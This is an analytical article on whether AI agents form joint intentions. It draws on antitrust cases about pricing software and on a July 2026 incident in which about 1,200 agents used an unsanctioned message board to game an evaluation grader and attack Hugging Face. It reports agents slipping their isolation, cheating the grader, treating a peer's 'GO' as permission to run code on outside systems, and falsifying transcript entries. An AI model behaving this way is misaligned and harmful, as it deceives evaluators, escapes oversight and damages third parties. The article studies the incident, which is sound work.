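In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued Las Vegas casino-hotels that licensed software from Cendyn. The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. On appeal they dropped this claim and argued only that the separate licences together raised prices, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (August 2025), but noted that an agreement among the hotels to follow the recommendations would "undoubtedly" be illegal.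 The full court refused to reconsider in December (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in July 2026, in a case about Atlantic City hotels that used Cendyn's software. The guests alleged that the hotels supplied non-public data on prices and occupancy, and that the software processed each hotel's data along with its competitors'. They also alleged that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90 per cent of the time, after years of selling rooms cheaply to attract gamblers. The court ruled that these allegations, if true, could support a finding that the hotels had conspired. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the lower court had read the same complaint as not alleging pooled data.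 A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* also treats pooling as an important difference from the Las Vegas case.

This was the first time a federal appeals court had let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests can now continue their lawsuit, but they have not yet proved that the hotels agreed to anything.

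Pooled data was also the main concern in the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Glad's speech *Old Crime, New Code* (May 2026) describes the November 2025 settlement. RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage can still sell pricing software, but the settlement limits how far one landlord's current data can influence another's rents.

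Some states have gone further. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that a 2025 California law protects people who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Complaints under California's competition statute no longer have to include facts tending to exclude independent action, the kind of proof the *Monsanto* standard would require. The same year, New York restricted software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them.

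In these cases, no court has yet had to decide what follows when AI agents reach an understanding by themselves. In a speech, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, raised the related question of what changes when a conspirator sends an AI agent to coordinate with other conspirators' agents. Glad answered that intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it, so an executive who knowingly uses an agent to fix prices is in the same position as one who sends an employee. Glad also warned companies that "The model did it" is no defence, but said that the speech did not preview a theory for bringing charges. Fish and colleagues describe a harder case, in which several merchants adopt pricing agents in good faith and none knows that the agents will keep prices high.

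### Why liability doesn't settle what the agents intended

An investigator of AI agents can borrow competition law's requirement that evidence should tend to exclude independent action, and is better placed than a court to meet it. The investigator can rerun an agent without its competitors' data and observe what it does, while a court has to infer from documents and testimony what a hotel would have charged without such data.

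A court's finding of liability is less useful as evidence of joint intention among agents, because liability depends on whether *firms* agreed. Under one precedent that Glad cites, the test is whether an arrangement joins separate decision-makers. Agents A and B work for the same company, so they create no agreement between competitors even if they agree on a plan, confirm it and help each other in ways that set back their own tasks. Conversely, two owners could meet, settle on a price and give it to two agents that know nothing about each other. The owners would have fixed prices even though their agents had no joint intention.

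Competition law also serves to deter collusion. The presumption in *Eturas* gives a travel agency a reason to object as soon as it reads a message like the one about the cap. California's rule makes it easier to bring a case when the evidence of an agreement is likely to be in the defendants' files. These may be good reasons to hold firms responsible, but they don't make silence or matching prices better evidence of what an agent intended. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that enforcement against tacit collusion among people already targets "conduct, not cognition".

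A dismissal can be just as uninformative. On appeal, the guests in the Las Vegas case dropped their claim that the hotels had an agreement with each other, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't show whether they had one.

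## Applying the tests to the July 2026 message-board incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation and to attack an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators could read what the agents wrote to each other and much of what they wrote to themselves, whereas a court deciding a pricing case rarely sees what the parties were thinking.

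The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning traces.

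About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of them were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90 per cent quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. One would expect such a high rate either if the agents had a common plan or if each thought the attack might help with its own task, so the rate does little to separate the two explanations.

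### What the agents knew

The records show which agents only read the board, which wrote on it, and which joined the attack. To check how well they could trace messages to their authors, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages and found the exact action that had produced the message in 93 cases.

Mutual awareness was widespread. Agents answered or addressed a particular agent in nearly 25,000 messages, a count that Wijk and colleagues think is too low. When one agent asks a question and another answers it, both know that someone else is there.

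The board was close to a public event for those who used it, since anyone reading it could see that others were reading and writing there too. Individual messages were much less public. The list of messages grew so long that one agent created a personal inbox where others could reach it. It then tried to leave a message in its partner's inbox, found that there wasn't one, and went back to the main board. An agent that posted a notice among tens of thousands of entries had no good reason to assume that everyone had seen it.

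Agents also couldn't always be sure who had written a message. On 13 July, one of them admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. At least 19 agents adopted digital signatures that day and sent 429 signed messages, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Many of the agents believed that the evaluation's grader would examine how they had obtained their answers, but the version OpenAI used didn't check this. Their belief can't have been common knowledge, because common knowledge has to be true. It could still have been mutual belief, and a joint persistent goal requires mutual belief rather than common knowledge.

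A shared mistake can help show how information spread. When agents make the same unusual mistake, one may have picked it up from another, or each may have taken it from the same source. Here, agents had drawn the mistaken conclusion from a published paper about the evaluation, but it also spread through the board. One agent included it in notes for a successor, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a post that warned other agents about the supposed check. So at least some agents were probably relying on what others had told them, which shows influence but not commitment.

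The agent that started the board was mistaken about how the group had formed. It thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and took this to mean they were a collective, but its own first message had inspired many of them.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

One agent did much of the early organising. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it, often through other agents that had passed on part of their own assignments.

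An assignment is only a proposal until the other agent accepts it. Wijk and colleagues sorted messages automatically and classed about 3,800 as coordination, roughly 6 per cent of the messages that weren't files. This category included assignments, plans, holds and vetoes. Acknowledgements were in a different category, so these figures don't show how many assignments other agents accepted.

A *hold* was a request that others stop doing something, usually because the sender was working on a shared resource. OpenAI describes an agent that asked the others to hold while it prepared its next step in the attack. Another agent reasoned that it had to respect this and wait for a "GO". But holds often failed. In one post, an agent complained that another agent's programs were blocking a queue and that the other agent had "ignored our pause requests". In a case from Wijk and colleagues, an agent noticed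 that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. This is better evidence than compliance in a group where everyone complies, because the agent had seen that it could ignore the hold. But it may have been following a rule without sharing any plan with the agent that issued the hold.

In the clearest case of a veto, an agent had found a way to email the owner of a restricted dataset and considered asking politely for access. It worried that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first didn't send it, although it wanted access and could have sent the email without asking the board. This fits Grosz and Hunsberger's rule that members change a group's activity only through a group decision. But the first agent already had doubts, and the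 veto may only have confirmed them.

*Taking over an absent partner's job.* The best evidence of a joint plan comes from a small team that was preparing an item for shared use. One member was responsible for putting it in place, and only that member was allowed to change it. The item disappeared, and the member responsible didn't respond. A teammate had its own copy and could have put it in place immediately. It first tested the copy, considered contacting two other members, weighed breaking the rule against leaving the team without the item, and looked at what the team had done in an earlier emergency. It then announced a countdown for objections and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The absent member later returned, thanked the teammate for taking over, and agreed to leave the new copy alone.

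The incident has nearly everything that Bratman's account would lead one to look for. The teammate helped with a problem that the plan hadn't covered, and tried to fit its help to its partner's role. The partner then changed its own plans to fit what the teammate had done. Private adaptation could explain why the teammate wanted the item replaced, since it probably hoped to benefit. It could also explain some caution, because two agents changing the same thing might spoil it. It explains less well why the teammate worried about the rule and looked for a precedent.

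The silence during the countdown is weak evidence of consent, since the agent with most reason to object was absent. That agent's thanks afterwards are much better evidence. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered, and the agent went ahead. Few agents could have read the announcement, thought about it and replied in that time, so it was hardly a real consultation. An investigator who counted only vetoes and countdowns would have put the two cases in the same category.

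### Promises, warnings and withdrawals

Some of the agents' projects needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's attempt at its task. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed the volunteer to go ahead, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would help hundreds of others. The message ended with "please honor commit". The volunteer was reluctant to waste its remaining time, but reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and concluded, "We'll honor."

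This seems to closely resemble the behaviour Gilbert describes. One party made a promise and then wavered, the other objected, and the first gave way. The reference to continuity suggests that the earlier promise mattered.

But the volunteer had other reasons too. When it first agreed, it had reasoned that "We should obey collective", which sounds more like obedience. Later it weighed the experiment's value to many agents against the low value of its own remaining chances, and an agent that had promised nothing could have made the same calculation. It may also have thought it was giving up little, because it believed its task was largely lost. Wijk and colleagues pieced the message together from two parts and aren't certain that the parts belong together. They also couldn't confirm that the volunteer ran the experiment, although its reasoning suggests that it was about to.

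Separating the effect of the promise from that of the calculation would require a second agent with the same poor prospects and the same information, but no promise to help. If that agent volunteered just as readily, the promise made no difference.

*Telling the others.* Agents with a joint persistent goal would have a duty to tell their partners when part of the work became impossible. Near the end of the attack, an agent found that a credential the group had been sharing no longer worked. It reasoned that it didn't need the credential itself but should still tell the board, and it posted that this line of work was no longer possible. Private adaptation explains this poorly, because the agent expected no benefit from posting. But the message took almost no effort, and an agent with a habit of reporting everything would have sent it too.

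A volunteer in another risky experiment promised to report back and was never heard from again. Within about ten minutes, other agents began warning the board not to repeat the experiment. The experiment had apparently ended the volunteer's run, so we can't judge its loyalty from its silence. The warnings show that the other agents were following what happened to the volunteer and wanted to keep the rest from ending the same way.

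*Helping after one's own work is done.* Hamann and colleagues tested whether a child who had already been rewarded would keep helping a partner. Some agents on the board similarly arranged for information to reach the others after they themselves had submitted answers, when they could no longer benefit. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic.

The agent that first suggested the idea, by contrast, removed its own, more ambitious version shortly before it finished, because it judged that the version was more likely to harm its result than to improve it. Wijk and colleagues don't mention it asking anyone for permission. An agent can leave a joint project when the drawbacks become too great, so one withdrawal doesn't prove that it never shared the aim. But on Gilbert's account, we would expect it to ask the others first, and on Bratman's, we would expect at least some attempt to limit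 the effect on their plans.

Other agents never joined. One read about the attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes another that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." These agents knew what the group was doing and how to take part, so they are the clearest examples of awareness without commitment. Their refusals also show that reading the board didn't force an agent to join, so the decisions of those that did are somewhat more informative.

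### Other explanations for the cooperation

Most of the agents seem to have had a common self-interest. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Hundreds of agents each had a reason to look for a way round the grader, because their tasks appeared impossible.

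Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, and label the reasons each gave. An agent could have more than one label.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
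| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that its task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the grader and 21 mentioned helping others, so at least 18 of those 21 also wanted the information. Most of the 100 therefore resemble Searle's business-school graduates without a pact, who all pursue the same goal and know that the others do.

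Self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. An agent that cared only about its own task could have read the board and posted nothing. In most cases, agents shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents leaving generally useful work to others while they concentrated on their own tasks. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

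However, the agents' generosity also weakens the case that they were committed to a joint plan. They helped strangers they had no agreement with, and at least one helped partly because the problem was interesting. If an agent helps everybody, its help to a partner is weak evidence that it is committed to that partner.

*Messages taken as instructions.* Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and an episode in OpenAI's account supports this. An agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that nobody had authorised it to, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as "GO authorization" and continued, although the second agent had no more right to permit the attack than it did. An agent that takes a peer's message as permission is behaving more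 like a subordinate than a partner. The hold, the promised experiment and many of the assignments could have worked in the same way.

The coordinating agents worked out the projects themselves, without a schedule from a person or supervising program, so obedience can't explain the whole incident. But much of it could have happened with only a few agents making plans and many others doing as they were told.

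According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model behind most of the activity had been trained to persist and to work with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents without a tool for collaboration had found unofficial ways to communicate, and the training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of ordinary training in which working with other agents was useful. So when copies of this model found a message board, they were likely to join in and to write about teams and owners, whatever they intended. They also understood very terse messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

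Training doesn't rule out a joint intention. People learn to cooperate as children, and their later agreements are still real. But training does change how agents can be expected to behave when they have agreed on nothing. Nobody has measured how often copies of this research model would wait for an absent stranger, or act as though bound by a promise they had never made.

*Separate steps that add up.* The incident as a whole may also have needed less planning than its size suggests. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) breaks it down into four kinds of behaviour: an agent leaves files in a shared place, a stuck agent asks for help, another posts a solution, and yet another uses it. None of these steps requires a plan for the whole. The shared-store experiment showed that agents can even succeed together without any sign that they know of each other. The agents on the board plainly did know of each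 other, and the breakdown leaves out the assignments, holds and vetoes, but it reasonably explains how an agent with no partners could contribute to the attack.

### How reliable the record is

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They made several errors that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents in the incident coordinated, and that they can't rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading. They also didn't have time to closely inspect the labels for those agents' reasons.

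Two of the investigators' twelve searches through the transcripts looked for large joint projects and for team structures. These would have been the most useful for judging joint intention, but the investigators had no time to read much of the resulting analysis.

The searches targeted the most relevant or interesting passages, so the report was more likely to include striking cases than ordinary ones. Suppose that agents have no commitments to each other, but 1 in 100 still writes something that sounds like keeping a promise. We would then expect about 12 such passages among 1,200 agents. A few good examples therefore show that a behavior occurred, but not how common it was. To find that out, an investigator would have to list all the promises in a random sample of transcripts and count how many the agents kept.

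There are smaller gaps too. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries agents had falsified. The ones the investigators found were all small tests, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones.

The investigators couldn't run the controls that would help most, because OpenAI had shut the research model down and restricted access to it. Other researchers could still run similar controls on current models. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuild reported incidents offline and pair each with a control that lacks only the supposed cause. Five current models made the reported mistakes in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with that cause, and in at most 1 per cent without it. The same design could test for commitment. Agents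 would share a harmless task and a message board, but only some of them would first agree on a plan. If those agents were more willing to wait for an absent partner, the agreement would explain the difference. The experiment would show what current models can do, though it couldn't establish what the agents of July 2026 intended.

### Verdicts for the board, the teams and the pairs

The board's 1,200 agents, taken as a whole, probably had no joint intention. They knew about each other, most wanted the same thing, and many used the same conventions. But there was no plan that all of them had accepted. Some ignored holds, some refused to take part, and agents moved between projects as their prospects changed. Their reasoning included words such as "swarm" and "collective", but an agent can think of itself as part of a group that has never agreed on anything. Some agents may have asked what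 would be best for the group, as team reasoning requires, but they had no good grounds for thinking that all the others did. If the AI-written summaries did exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, the case for a board-wide joint intention is even weaker.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are a slightly harder case. They had a more specific goal, and coordinating agents divided up the work. Still, the reasons they gave were mostly their own, and only a quarter of the sampled agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Some groups within the attack may have had joint intentions that the attackers as a whole lacked.

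*Small teams.* At least one team probably did have a joint intention in Bratman's sense, if "intention" refers to the role a plan plays. The agents in the team with the absent member had a division of work and a rule about who could change what, and they respected both when dealing with a failure. The evidence for a joint intention would be weaker if the teammate would have waited just as patiently for any stranger who claimed to own the item. Wijk and colleagues describe other teams in less detail, including some whose members all had the same task, and these may not all have worked like this one.

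The agent that started the board and its successor had the same task. The successor asked for the first agent's notes and offered to collaborate, and the first agent sent them because the successor had much more time left. The request and the acceptance were both open, so the two agents probably agreed to work together. But a handover needs little further cooperation, and the successor soon went on to direct projects of its own, so the evidence for a continuing joint intention is weak.

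Another pair of agents traded favours. One asked the other to keep a program running that might help with its task, and offered to do the same in return. The other replied that its program was running. Each had a selfish reason to take part, and either could have stopped once the exchange no longer benefited it. Gilbert would distinguish such an exchange of promises from a joint commitment, and the exchange can be explained just by each agent choosing its best reply to the other.

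The volunteer and the agent that pressed it to keep its word behaved as if they were jointly committed, at least briefly. They didn't clearly share an intention in Bratman's sense, since the volunteer wanted to wait and gave way partly because it thought it had little left to lose. Nobody has confirmed that the volunteer ran the experiment, so any judgment about the pair depends on what it wrote beforehand.
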